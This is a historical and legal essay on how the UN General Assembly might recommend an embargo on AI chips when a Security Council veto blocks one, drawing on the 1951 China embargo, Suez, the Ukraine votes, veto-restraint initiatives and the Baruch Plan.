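When a veto blocks the Security Council, the UN General Assembly can recommend that states act anyway. In May 1951, it recommended that they stop selling strategic goods to China, whose troops were fighting UN forces in Korea, and 37 of the UN's 60 members reported taking action. The recommendation was not legally binding, and Britain relaxed its embargo six years later. The 1951 embargo is still the closest precedent for an international ban on selling AI chips to a state that a veto protects.

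### Calling the Assembly

The Council was able to support South Korea in June 1950 only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. When the Soviet Union returned in August, the United States looked for a way around Soviet vetoes. In November, the Assembly adopted resolution 377 A (V), known as Uniting for Peace.

The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950) requires the Assembly to consider a matter immediately if disagreement among the permanent members has kept the Security Council from exercising its responsibility for peace and there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, but it can recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A prohibited training run would probably be no more than a threat, so the Assembly could recommend only measures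 short of force, such as an embargo.

If the Assembly is not in session, it can hold an emergency special session within 24 hours. A majority of UN members, currently 97 of 193, can call one. The Council can also call one with nine of its fifteen votes (originally seven of eleven), and no permanent member can veto the call. Under Article 18 of the Charter, a recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, so 60 votes to 30 would be enough even if the other 103 members abstained. Gaston's *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* reports that the Assembly now debates every veto in any case, as it did after one on the Strait of Hormuz. These debates do not give governments a recommendation to act on unless the Assembly adopts a resolution.

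Besides providing a way to call meetings, the resolution created a commission to observe dangerous situations and asked governments to keep troops ready for UN service. The commission could enter a country only with that country's consent, and governments largely ignored the request for troops.

### The embargo on China

On 30 November 1950, the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution that called on China to withdraw from Korea. The government in Beijing could not veto it, because the Nationalist government in Taiwan held China's seat until 1971. The Soviet veto was therefore a case of shielding another state, and the Assembly did not have to confront a permanent member over its own conduct.

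On 31 January 1951, the Council unanimously removed Korea from its agenda, according to a note to the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 498 (V)* (1951). Article 12 of the Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is exercising its functions in it. On 1 February, the Assembly found that China had engaged in aggression, by 44 votes to 7 with 9 abstentions. It asked a committee of fourteen governments to consider further measures, although Burma and Yugoslavia declined to take part. The Assembly has since become less cautious about Article 12, and in 2004 the International Court of Justice accepted that both bodies can deal with the same matter at once.

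Britain wanted to limit those measures. It governed Hong Kong, which depended on trade with China. In a note that a British diplomat showed to the State Department, the Foreign Office opposed political sanctions and said that if mediation failed, Britain could support only "a selective embargo on strategic materials".

The Assembly recommended such an embargo on 18 May 1951, in resolution 500 (V). Forty-seven members voted in favour and none against, eight abstained, and the five members of the Soviet bloc did not vote. According to the United Nations' *Political and Security Questions*, the resolution recommended that every state:

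- stop shipments to China and North Korea of arms, atomic energy materials, petroleum, strategic transport materials and items useful for making arms
- decide which of its own exports the embargo covered, and control them
- prevent traders from getting around other states' controls
- cooperate with other states and report to the committee within 30 days

The committee added advice that would suit a chip embargo. It expected traders to re-export goods through third countries, so it wanted the country of origin to obtain assurances about end use before shipment. Other states were supposed to help check those assurances and to avoid selling China more of the goods that others had embargoed.

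The Soviet Union argued that only the Security Council could impose an embargo. India, which abstained, said that the states concerned had already stopped these exports, so the resolution would not reduce China's supplies, and that it might obstruct peace talks. India was right about the largest exporter, the United States, which had stopped its trade with China in December 1950. But the resolution led Hong Kong to ban all strategic exports to China in June 1951.

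### Who followed it, and for how long

Of the 37 member states that reported action in 1951, 35 were among the 47 that had voted for the embargo, and two, Indonesia and Sweden, had abstained. Colombia turned the recommendation into a legal ban by a decree of 22 June, which the United Nations circulated. Italy, Spain and West Germany complied although they were not yet UN members. India, Pakistan and Burma replied that they did not export the listed goods to China, and the Soviet bloc's delegates refused to forward the resolution to their governments.

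The committee did not monitor very closely, although United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* (2024) describes it as a sanctions monitoring body. The day after the reports were due, a British minister told Parliament that he did not know what procedure the committee would use for them (Hansard, 1951). The resolution had not prescribed a form for the reports, so they were hard to compare.

The CIA's *Dear Mr. Moline* (July 1951) found that no important trading country had an embargo as comprehensive as the American one. Other Western countries' embargo lists left out many kinds of steel plate, ball bearings, milling machines and electric motors. Traders were also moving goods through Karachi, Bombay, Calcutta, Singapore, Manila and Macao to avoid the controls in Hong Kong.

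Governments continued to disagree about what the embargo covered. The Spectator (1953) reported that Britain had drawn up a list of banned goods and persuaded most of its allies to accept it, while the United States took the resolution as grounds for stopping almost all trade. The Assembly had left each state to decide which goods the embargo covered, so both could claim to be complying.

Rubber was another problem. Malaya and Indonesia had promised to stop selling it to China, but Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) was not a UN member and had made no such promise. By October 1952 Ceylon was China's main supplier, according to *Memorandum by M. G. Lyon of the Office of International Trade*, and that December it agreed to exchange rubber for Chinese rice.

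British and Hong Kong exports to China fell from $288 million in 1951 to $104 million in 1952, according to an archive article from the New Statesman (2026). But China's total trade grew from about $1.2 billion in 1950 to $3 billion in 1953, and the Soviet bloc's share rose from a quarter to three-quarters. On those figures, trade with the rest of the world fell only from about $900 million to $750 million, while trade with the bloc grew more than sevenfold. The embargo did not isolate China, although China's new government would probably have turned to the Soviet Union without it.

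The fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953, but the embargo continued. By then the United States and its allies had set up a special committee on trade with China, and they banned the export of more goods to China than to the Soviet bloc. A CIA paper describes growing pressure from 1954 to relax these controls, chiefly from Britain, France, Japan and West Germany. In May 1956, the British government still gave the 1951 resolution as the legal reason for its embargo (Hansard, 1956).

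On 30 May 1957, the Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced that Britain would apply the same embargo lists to China and the Soviet bloc. He expected most allies to do the same (Hansard, 1957), and most did. By then the extra bans on China were probably having little effect. The CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations* gives an American estimate that removing them would raise exports to China only very slightly. The wider embargo had lasted six years, almost four of them after the armistice, and the United States kept its own near-total ban until 1971.

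### Suez: two permanent members withdraw

In July 1956, Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, in which Britain and France had large interests. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret agreement with the British and French governments, which gave them a pretext to send troops to the canal. On 30 October, Britain and France vetoed draft Security Council resolutions that called on Israel to withdraw.

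During the Suez crisis in 1956, Yugoslavia proposed an emergency special session of the General Assembly, the first under Uniting for Peace. The Security Council agreed by seven votes to two, with two abstentions. Britain and France voted against it but could not veto the decision because it was procedural. On 2 November, the Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5.

Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, wanted a UN force to supervise the ceasefire. On 4 November, the Assembly gave Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld 48 hours to produce a plan. He proposed lightly armed troops from countries other than the permanent members, who would enter Egypt with its consent and stand between the armies. The first troops arrived on 15 November, and the force grew to about 6,000 soldiers from ten countries.

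Britain and France had stopped fighting on the night of 6 November, before any UN soldier arrived, mainly for financial reasons. Britain was spending its currency reserves to defend the pound, and the United States would not support a loan from the International Monetary Fund until the British agreed to stop fighting and then to withdraw. The United States also held back emergency oil supplies after Egypt blocked the canal. France could not easily continue alone. The Soviet Union threatened both countries with rockets, but this probably mattered less than the financial pressure. The last British and French troops left on 22 December, and the UN force allowed both governments to present the withdrawal as a handover.

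The Assembly's vote on Suez was useful because it isolated Britain and France and gave them a way out, but the United States, rather than the Assembly, could make staying too expensive. The UN force also had to leave when Egypt withdrew its consent in May 1967, less than three weeks before the next war with Israel.

### What "action" belongs to the Council

The Soviet Union refused to pay for the Suez force, and both the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for a later force in the Congo. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs were UN expenses, which members must share. In its Certain Expenses opinion of July 1962, the Court held by nine votes to five that they were.

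The dispute was over Article 11 of the Charter, which lets the Assembly make recommendations on peace and security but requires it to refer to the Council any question "on which action is necessary". The Soviet Union took "action" to include the measures listed in Chapter VII, which would have barred the Assembly from sending troops or recommending an embargo. The Court took it to mean coercive or enforcement action, which only the Council can order. It noted that the Council's responsibility for peace is "primary", not exclusive. The Suez force was not enforcement action, because Egypt had consented to it.

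The opinion does not clearly settle whether the Assembly can recommend an embargo. A target could argue that losing its imports is coercion even if nobody ordered the exporters to stop selling. But a state is normally free to stop selling something unless a treaty requires it to continue, so the Assembly would be recommending only what states may do anyway. The Court's 1986 judgment for Nicaragua supports this view, holding that the American trade embargo did not break the customary rule against intervention, although it did breach the friendship treaty between the two countries. The Assembly has also recommended a boycott before, of South African goods in November 1962. Stopping foreign ships at sea would be much harder to justify, because states have no general freedom to do that.

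Gulf Today (2023) reports that member states can ignore the Assembly's recommendations without consequences. Governments that follow one have limited legal protection, because doing so does not excuse them from their other obligations. Under Article 103 of the Charter, binding Council sanctions override other treaties, but an Assembly recommendation does not.

A government that restricted chip exports might therefore have to rely on the security exception in World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which covers measures taken in an "emergency in international relations". An Assembly resolution could support its case. In 2019, a WTO panel cited one as part of its evidence that such an emergency existed between Russia and Ukraine.

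The 1962 opinion was advisory, and the Soviet Union and France still refused to pay. In 1964 the Assembly went almost a whole session without formal votes to avoid deciding whether the debtors had lost theirs. The following year the United States gave up trying to make them pay. An AI measure that depended on compulsory contributions could meet the same resistance.

### Votes on Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

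On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine and demanded that it withdraw. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained. Two days later, the Council voted by the same count to call an emergency special session of the General Assembly, and Russia could not veto this decision. On 2 March, the Assembly demanded withdrawal by 141 votes to 5. Only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia.

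| Date | Main subject | For, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2022 | Demand that Russia withdraw | 141, 5, 35 |
| 12 October 2022 | Rejection of Russia's annexations | 143, 5, 35 |
| 14 November 2022 | Reparations and a register of damage | 94, 14, 73 |
| 23 February 2023 | Principles for a lasting peace | 141, 7, 32 |
| 24 February 2025 | A just and lasting peace | 93, 18, 65 |
| 24 February 2026 | A ceasefire and a lasting peace | 107, 12, 51 |

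Support in the Assembly depended heavily on what a resolution proposed. It fell by 49 votes between October and November 2022, when the Assembly moved from condemning Russia's annexation of Ukrainian territory to calling for Russia to pay reparations. A recommendation to restrict chip sales would also go beyond condemnation, and governments that rely on the target state for trade or loans would have good reason to abstain.

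Support also depended on the United States. In February 2025, it voted against a text similar to one it had supported two years earlier, according to the United Nations. A year later, a resolution calling for an immediate ceasefire received 107 votes in favour (United Nations, 2026). The United States abstained after failing to get a separate vote on paragraphs about Ukraine's territorial integrity and international law (Arab News, *US abstains in UN vote voicing support for Ukraine*, 2026). A Russian representative dismissed the proposed ceasefire as a pause for Ukraine to rearm (United Nations, *UN / Ukraine General Assembly*). Massoud's *UN General Assembly backs resolution for lasting peace in Ukraine* (2026) described the Assembly as more divided than in its earlier votes, although the total in favour was higher than in 2025.

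None of these resolutions made Russia withdraw, but the one on reparations led to a register of claims for damage, as the Assembly had recommended. Members of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation) and several other governments set up the register in The Hague in May 2023, and it opened for claims in April 2024. In December 2025, more than thirty governments signed a convention to create a commission that would assess the claims, but nobody has yet secured the money to pay them.

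The Assembly did not recommend economic sanctions against Russia. The United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted chip exports to Russia on their own authority in the first weeks of the war, so suppliers evidently do not need a UN vote to act together. A government's vote also does not guarantee that it will join them. Turkey voted to condemn the invasion but did not impose sanctions, and traders there and in China supplied Russia with Western chips.

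### Evidence for later trials

In 2014, Russia and China vetoed a draft Security Council resolution to refer crimes in Syria to the International Criminal Court. In December 2016, the General Assembly voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create an investigative body, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism. The Mechanism, based in Geneva, collects and preserves evidence of serious crimes committed in Syria since March 2011. It prepares files on individuals for courts that have jurisdiction but does not prosecute anyone.

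Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers by creating a body to do a prosecutor's work without Syria's consent. The Assembly's supporters replied, persuasively, that Article 22 of the Charter lets it create the subsidiary bodies it needs, and that this one can neither arrest anyone nor compel witnesses to talk. The mechanism has supported investigators and prosecutors in several European countries, where courts have convicted people for crimes in Syria.

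It has to rely on others for evidence. Much of its material came from Syrian activists, other UN bodies and governments, and it could not work inside Syria before Assad fell. It also started slowly, in part because it depended at first on voluntary contributions. The Secretary-General appointed its first head more than six months after the vote.

The Assembly could create a similar body for a breach of an AI agreement if a permanent member vetoed a panel of experts or expelled the AI agency's inspectors. The body could preserve the kinds of evidence such a panel would have used, along with testimony from engineers who had left the country. The Assembly could avoid a six-month wait by creating the body when the agreement enters into force, so that it has a budget and staff before anyone breaks the rules.

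### What a vote on chips could add

Suppose the AI agency finds that China has trained a model above the treaty limit, and China vetoes a ban on selling it chips. Nine Council members call an emergency special session, and the Assembly recommends that all states stop selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The United States already controls exports of some of these goods, and China describes those controls as an attempt to preserve a monopoly. A vote based on the agency's finding would give other governments a better answer to that charge and might make it easier for the Netherlands or Japan to restrict their own companies' sales. It could also help persuade transit countries to check re-exports.

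Which states voted for a resolution would matter much more than how many did. A resolution that passed by 70 votes to 30 with the support of the main producing states would do more than one that passed by 140 to 5 if those states kept selling. In November 1950, Troy Perkins, an American official, thought that acting alone against China would have only a "marginal effect", according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. An American chip ban would have a larger effect today, because American companies design many of the leading chips, but other countries could still weaken it by selling equipment or substitutes.

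The small number of suppliers should make an embargo on AI chips easier to enforce than the 1951 embargo on China. The CIA noted at the time that China's industrialisation did not necessarily need the most advanced technology, and many countries could sell it steel or rubber. Only a few companies can make the best AI chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines used to print them. However, Chinese companies make their own AI chips, and a long embargo would give them a strong incentive to improve them. China could also keep using the chips it already had.

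Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, but Taiwan is not a UN member. In 1951, the government in Taiwan voted for the embargo from China's seat, which Beijing now holds. The Assembly could again address "every State" and leave Taiwan to comply voluntarily, as Italy and West Germany did, but China would oppose any wording that implied Taiwan was a state.

A new resolution should also have fewer gaps than the 1951 resolution. The Assembly could attach a common list of chips and equipment, defined by technical performance, so that governments could not each write their own. The list should cover rented computing power as well as goods. Governments could report licences, refusals and suspected re-exports on a standard form. The resolution should specify what would end the embargo, such as the AI agency's confirmation that the model had been secured and inspectors had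 returned. Exporters in the 1950s had no such condition to wait for, and they grew tired of controls that had outlasted the war.

An embargo would be far less likely if the United States were the accused. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off supplies that American developers need, but Taiwan relies on the United States for arms, and the Dutch company ASML uses American parts in its machines. Britain gave way in 1956 because the United States could withhold money Britain urgently needed, and no state that might vote against the United States over AI has comparable power over it.

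## Attempts to limit the veto and to reform the Council

By September 2026, 128 governments had backed a French and Mexican proposal that permanent members stop using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Since 2022, the General Assembly has met to discuss every veto. The Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes, although Council members have largely ignored this duty since the 1950s. None of these measures would keep the United States or China from vetoing sanctions on itself for breaking an AI agreement. A Charter amendment could, but both countries would have to ratify it.

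### Promises not to use the veto

Governments that sign France and Mexico's *Political statement on the suspension of the veto* (2015) support a voluntary agreement among the five permanent members not to use the veto in cases of genocide, crimes against humanity and large-scale war crimes. The idea dates from late 1999, when planners in the French foreign ministry looked for ways to curb the veto in humanitarian crises. Earlier that year, NATO had intervened in Kosovo without going through the Council, where it feared a Russian veto.

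Also in 2015, the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) group, now 27 governments that want the Council to work more openly, launched a code of conduct for both elected and permanent members of the Council. In paragraph 2, quoted in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Code of Conduct regarding Security Council action against genocide, crimes against humanity* (2015), states promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to end or prevent the same three kinds of crime. The drafters added the word "credible" to win British support, according to Security Council Report. An elected member can keep the promise by abstaining, though, which hurts a draft as much as a "no" vote.

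The French and Mexican initiative has gained supporters quickly in recent months, while support for the ACT code has stalled. The initiative had 107 supporters in March 2026, and another 21 joined in the four months before 21 September, according to Fakti.bg's *Mexico and France want an end to the veto on mass atrocities* (2026). The ACT Group's *List of Supporters of the Code of Conduct regarding Security Council action* (2024) included 130 UN members in January 2024, and Security Council Report found the same number two years later, plus two observers, the Holy See and Palestine.

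France hoped to put a resolution on veto restraint to a vote in the Assembly once 129 states, two-thirds of the members, had signed its initiative. In September the initiative was one signatory short. The resolution would not be binding, according to *France says 11 more countries back limiting vetoes at UN Security Council*, but French officials hope it would make a veto harder to cast.

The permanent members are split:

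- **France** promised in 2015 not to use its own veto in cases of mass atrocity, and it supports the ACT code.
- **The United Kingdom** has supported the code for years and joined the French and Mexican initiative on 21 September 2026. The promises cost France and Britain little, because neither has cast a veto since December 1989.
- **The United States** has signed neither text. In April 2023 its delegate told the Assembly that it would refrain from the veto except in rare, extraordinary circumstances, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Holds First-Ever Debate on Historic Veto Resolution*. It cast eight vetoes between October 2023 and September 2025.
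- **Russia** has signed neither text and defends the veto as "the cornerstone" of the UN, as Scoop's *General Assembly Debates Security Council’s Rising Veto Use* reports.
- **China** has signed neither text. It reportedly joined Russia and the United States in 2005 in keeping a call for veto restraint out of a declaration by world leaders. But it rarely acts alone. Every veto it has cast since 2007 was alongside Russia, and it has often abstained when Russia vetoed by itself.

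A breach of an AI agreement would fall outside both texts. A company or government that trains a model above the legal limit has not attacked anyone. Even an AI accident that killed thousands of people would not normally be genocide or a crime against humanity, because those crimes require intent or knowledge. The promises would apply if an army carried out a massacre, whether or not it used AI.

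To extend the pledge to AI, governments would have to add a new trigger, such as a finding by the AI agency that a state had seriously broken the agreement. The same finding could be used to decide whether a draft resolution was "credible". Many current supporters signed because of Rwanda and Syria, and they might object that adding AI would weaken the commitment on mass atrocities. The United States and China would object in order to protect their own AI programmes. In 2001, a commission set up by Canada proposed that permanent members not veto humanitarian interventions unless their "vital state interests" were involved. If an AI pledge included that exception, both governments would surely invoke it.

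### Explaining a veto to the Assembly

Resolution 76/262, the UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the matter. The Assembly invites the Council to send a report at least 72 hours beforehand and lets the state that cast the veto speak first. Vetoing states do not have to explain themselves, but by March 2026 all of them had chosen to.

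Liechtenstein led the initiative, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 April 2022. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among its 83 sponsors. Security Council Report suggests that the three saw a chance to criticise Russia, which had just vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The United States may also have thought it had little to lose, since most American vetoes concern Israel and the Palestinians, a subject the Assembly already discussed often.

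Permanent members used the veto on 22 occasions between the start of the rule and 10 November 2026. The table adds two later vetoes to the record in United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), which was updated to August 2026. It counts Russia's same-day vetoes of two amendments on Ukraine as one occasion.

| Subject | Occasions | Who cast the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Israel and the Palestinians | 10 | United States (8), China and Russia together (2) |
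| Ukraine | 2 | Russia |
| Aid to Syria | 2 | Russia |
| North Korea | 2 | Russia (1), China and Russia together (1) |
| Mali | 1 | Russia |
| Weapons in outer space | 1 | Russia |
| Sudan | 1 | Russia |
| Strait of Hormuz | 1 | China and Russia |
| Iran | 1 | China and Russia |
| Western Sahara | 1 | Russia |

Russia took part in 14 of these vetoes, the United States in eight and China in five. Four of the 22 concerned weapons control, the subject closest to an AI agreement. Russia vetoed all four drafts, and China joined it on two.

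The figures do not suggest that the rule has deterred anyone. Security Council Report counts 37 vetoed drafts from 2015 to 2024, with 21 in the seven years before the rule and 16 after it. The rate rose from about three a year to about six, and has fallen to about three since the start of 2025. The war in Gaza explains much of the rise, since half of the 16 drafts concerned Israel and the Palestinians. Permanent members may have decided against other vetoes to avoid a debate, but no one has documented a case.

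In July 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution to keep aid flowing into Syria from Turkey, and the Council then agreed on a compromise. Denmark told the Assembly that the united position of the ten elected members may have helped. That is possible, but the Assembly's debate cannot have caused the compromise, because the Council reached it before the Assembly met.

None of the first fourteen debates under the rule produced a resolution. The Assembly did adopt resolutions after some of the other vetoes, but through emergency special sessions, which existed long before 2022. It held two more debates in 2026, on 1 October about the veto that ended the expert panel on Iran (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026) and on 10 November about Russia's veto on Western Sahara.

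At the November meeting, France said that the veto requires restraint and called Russia's use of it unjustifiable, according to Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026). Russia replied that the American draft had marginalised the Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, and blamed Western "hypocrisy" for the defeat of its own draft, according to Europa Press' *Rusia defiende su veto a la resolución de EEUU sobre el Sáhara* (2026). The peacekeepers' mandate had ended ten days before the meeting.

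Governments disagree about the value of these debates. Liechtenstein said in 2024 that a veto was no longer the end of the conversation, while Brazil complained that many of the meetings had served to amplify accusations (both in the United Nations' *On Heels of Two Vetoes Cast in Security Council*). The rule also does not cover hidden vetoes, in which a permanent member only threatens to vote against a draft, because a threat does not trigger a debate in the Assembly.

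Resolution 76/262 has the advantage of already covering vetoes on AI, since it applies to every veto whatever the subject. If the United States vetoed a demand to stop an illegal training run, the Assembly would have to meet within ten working days. Unless supporters of the AI agreement prepared for that meeting, the Assembly would probably hold another debate and adopt nothing. The scholars Oona Hathaway and Stewart Patrick have suggested a standing working group to help the Assembly adopt a resolution after a veto. For AI, such a group could keep a draft recommendation on chip exports ready and add the agency's findings when a case arose.

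### The duty of a party to a dispute to abstain

Article 27(3) of the Charter contains the only legal limit on who may vote in the Council. It provides that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" in decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under Article 52(3), on settling local disputes through regional organisations. The duty binds both elected and permanent members.

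Members followed the rule at first. Between 1946 and 1951, India abstained under it four times, the United Kingdom three times and Egypt once. Security Council Report cites a study by the legal scholar Enrico Milano that found 16 violations between 1952 and 1990. Argentina seems to have been the last member to abstain and cite the rule, in 1960, when the Council considered its complaint that Israel had abducted the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory.

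Russia's war on Ukraine has revived interest in the duty to abstain. When Russia vetoed a draft on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member objected to its voting. The other permanent members may have kept quiet to avoid later challenges to their own votes. After the invasion of 2022, Norway, then a Council member, said that Russia should have abstained. The Pact for the Future, a programme of reforms that world leaders adopted in September 2024, calls for states to respect the Charter in full, including Article 27(3). In November 2025, nine governments outside the Council, two of them speaking for larger groups, repeated the call at a Council debate, but no Council member did.

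A state that wants to keep voting can avoid the rule by arguing that it is not a party to the dispute, that the matter is a "situation" rather than a dispute, or that the draft does not fall under Chapter VI. The Assembly could define these terms in a resolution or ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. More simply, sponsors could cite Chapter VI in the draft, which they do not usually do.

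The duty of a party to a dispute to abstain under Article 27(3) would not apply to votes on sanctions, which fall under Chapter VII, because it covers only decisions under Chapter VI and Article 52(3). It may not even have covered Nicaragua's October 1986 request that the Council seek American compliance with the International Court of Justice's judgment, since Nicaragua relied on Article 94, which is in Chapter XIV.

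But the duty to abstain could help with steps short of sanctions. Under Chapter VI, the Council can investigate a dispute that might endanger peace and recommend how to settle it. For example, the United States might accuse China of exceeding the training limit, and a member might propose that the Council urge China to admit inspectors. If the two governments are parties to a dispute, both must abstain, so China could not veto the draft, which would need nine votes from the other thirteen members. Russia could still veto it, because the rule applies only to parties to the dispute. China could also refuse the inspectors, since the Council would only have made a recommendation.

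### Amending the Charter

An amendment to the UN Charter could remove the veto altogether or only for cases such as a proven breach of an AI agreement. Under Article 108, two-thirds of all UN members must adopt the amendment in the General Assembly. It takes effect when two-thirds of the members, currently 129, have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Council. In the United States, ratification would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting.

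Article 109 also allows for a general conference to review the Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call one, so no permanent member can prevent it. But its proposals need the same ratifications, so each of the five could still block them. The UN has never held such a conference.

Governments have enlarged the Council only once. In December 1963, the Assembly voted 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to add four elected members to the original eleven. The amendment also raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. Among the permanent members, France and the Soviet Union voted against it, the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, and only the government in Taiwan, which held China's seat, voted in favour, but all five had ratified it by the end of August 1965.

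The permanent members probably gave way because UN membership had more than doubled since 1945, mostly through decolonisation, and none of them wanted to be the one to keep the new states out. This is an encouraging precedent for enlargement because it shows that a government can oppose an amendment in the Assembly and still ratify it. It is much weaker evidence that the veto can be reformed, because the amendment did not change the veto.

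In the Pact for the Future, governments called the veto a "key element" of Council reform and promised to intensify their efforts to agree on its future, including limits on its scope and use. They have negotiated reform in the Assembly since 2009 and still disagree about who should get new seats and whether those seats should carry a veto. In March 2026, Security Council Report judged that a Charter amendment was unlikely soon and that the veto would probably stay in its current form for the foreseeable future.

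All five permanent members say they support some enlargement of the Council, but they favour different versions. France wants permanent seats for African states, Japan, Germany and Brazil, according to Karama's *France and Spain renew push to curb UN veto power* (2025). The United Kingdom has long taken a similar position and also supports a permanent seat for India. The Biden administration proposed two permanent African seats in September 2024 but opposed giving new members a veto. Russia favours more seats for Asia, Africa and Latin America but opposes adding Japan and Germany because it sees them as additional Western votes. China wants more developing countries on the Council, especially African ones, and opposes a permanent seat for Japan.

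The candidates for new permanent seats disagree with the United States about the veto. In the 2023 debate, India's delegate said that either all nations should have equal voting rights or new permanent members must also get the veto. African governments oppose the veto in principle but demand it for their own permanent seats for as long as anyone has it. Ecuador argued in the same debate that no more states should receive it.

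Giving more states a veto would make enforcement harder. If each permanent member independently had a one in ten chance of vetoing a given measure, the chance of at least one veto would be about 41 percent with five members and about 69 percent with eleven. Real governments coordinate, so the increase would be smaller, but each new veto would let another state protect itself and its friends. India, for example, could use a veto to block measures over a prohibited training run in an Indian data centre.

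Adding permanent members without a veto might help a little. Japan and Germany have companies that supply essential parts of the chip industry, and they might enforce a ban more willingly if they had helped to write it. African, Asian and Latin American members would weaken Russia's complaint that those regions have too little say over AI in the Council. But the United States and China could still veto any measure against themselves.

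### A veto pledge inside an AI agreement

A new promise in the AI agreement itself looks more feasible than any general reform of the veto. Each permanent member that joined would promise not to veto measures against another state once the AI agency had found a serious breach. The promise would not need 129 ratifications, and negotiators could ask for it when the United States and China had already decided that they wanted limits on AI. France and the United Kingdom could accept it easily. China might too, since it has rarely vetoed anything without Russia.

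The pledge would be less reliable than a snapback clause. If a government broke it, the Council would still count that government's vote, and the other parties could only complain of a violation. Russia could also veto the measures if it stayed outside the agreement. The pledge would be most useful for measures that nobody could list in advance, such as an order to secure a particular stolen model.

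The pledge would not apply to a permanent member's own breach, but the negotiators could add a smaller promise that would. The parties could agree to treat any disagreement over compliance as a dispute under Chapter VI, and to abstain when the Council votes on a request for inspection. The United States or China would then lose only the power to block a recommendation that it could still refuse to follow. Even this is not achievable for now, given the American opposition to global controls in September 2026, but a government already willing to join an AI agreement might not consider it a large additional concession.

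## The Baruch Plan of 1946: nuclear control without a veto

In June 1946, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, and insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a government that broke the rules. The Soviet Union, which had no atomic bomb and few allies in the UN, rejected the plan. Ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for it that December, but it also needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The clause on the veto gave the Soviet Union a good reason to object, but the plan would probably have failed even without that clause.

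### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The General Assembly created the Commission in January 1946 to propose ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses and remove atomic weapons from national arsenals. The Commission had the same members as the Security Council plus Canada, according to *Evatt to Chifley* (Evatt, 1946), a cable from Australia's foreign minister.

To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy. The committee enlisted five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. The consultants finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) in March.

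The consultants assumed that inspection alone would not work, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode can teach about AI and similar technologies. Acheson later told Ross, an adviser in the American delegation, that inspectors would see nothing conclusive until the last stages of making a weapon, which went so fast that the discovery would come too late (Ross, *Memorandum of Conversation*).

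The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and dangerous plants. Scientists of many nationalities would run the plants together and notice any diversion of material as they worked. Governments could keep safer activities, such as power stations, under licence. Only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found anyone else running one would not need to prove what it was for.

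According to an American government history from OSTI, the consultants deliberately left out penalties because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Their main safeguard was to spread the authority's plants across several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs.

The scheme also relied on "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticised this idea soon after the report came out, and it turned out not to work.

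### What Baruch added

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the report, Zaidi and Dafoe write. He kept the authority, but left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added a system of punishment. On 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the Commission that the treaty should fix penalties in advance for five violations:

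- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing a plant or other property that the authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one

A state could commit any of the last four before it had a bomb. The fourth would presumably have covered North Korea's refusal of inspectors in 1993.

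Baruch said that the question of punishment went "straight to the veto power", and that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He objected to the veto because a violation would leave little time for debate. He estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might produce a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He wanted to remove the veto only in atomic matters. He also suggested that the UN could punish individuals, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg.

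Baruch did not explain who would decide that a state had committed a violation or who would carry out the punishment. He also did not propose amending the Charter, although the veto came from it. By the autumn his staff were looking for a solution in Article 51, on self-defence, which they hoped to read as an obligation to act against a violator as well as a right.

Truman endorsed the plan within a week, in a news conference published by The American Presidency Project. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that the speech was warmly received, but that many delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

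### Why Acheson thought it a mistake

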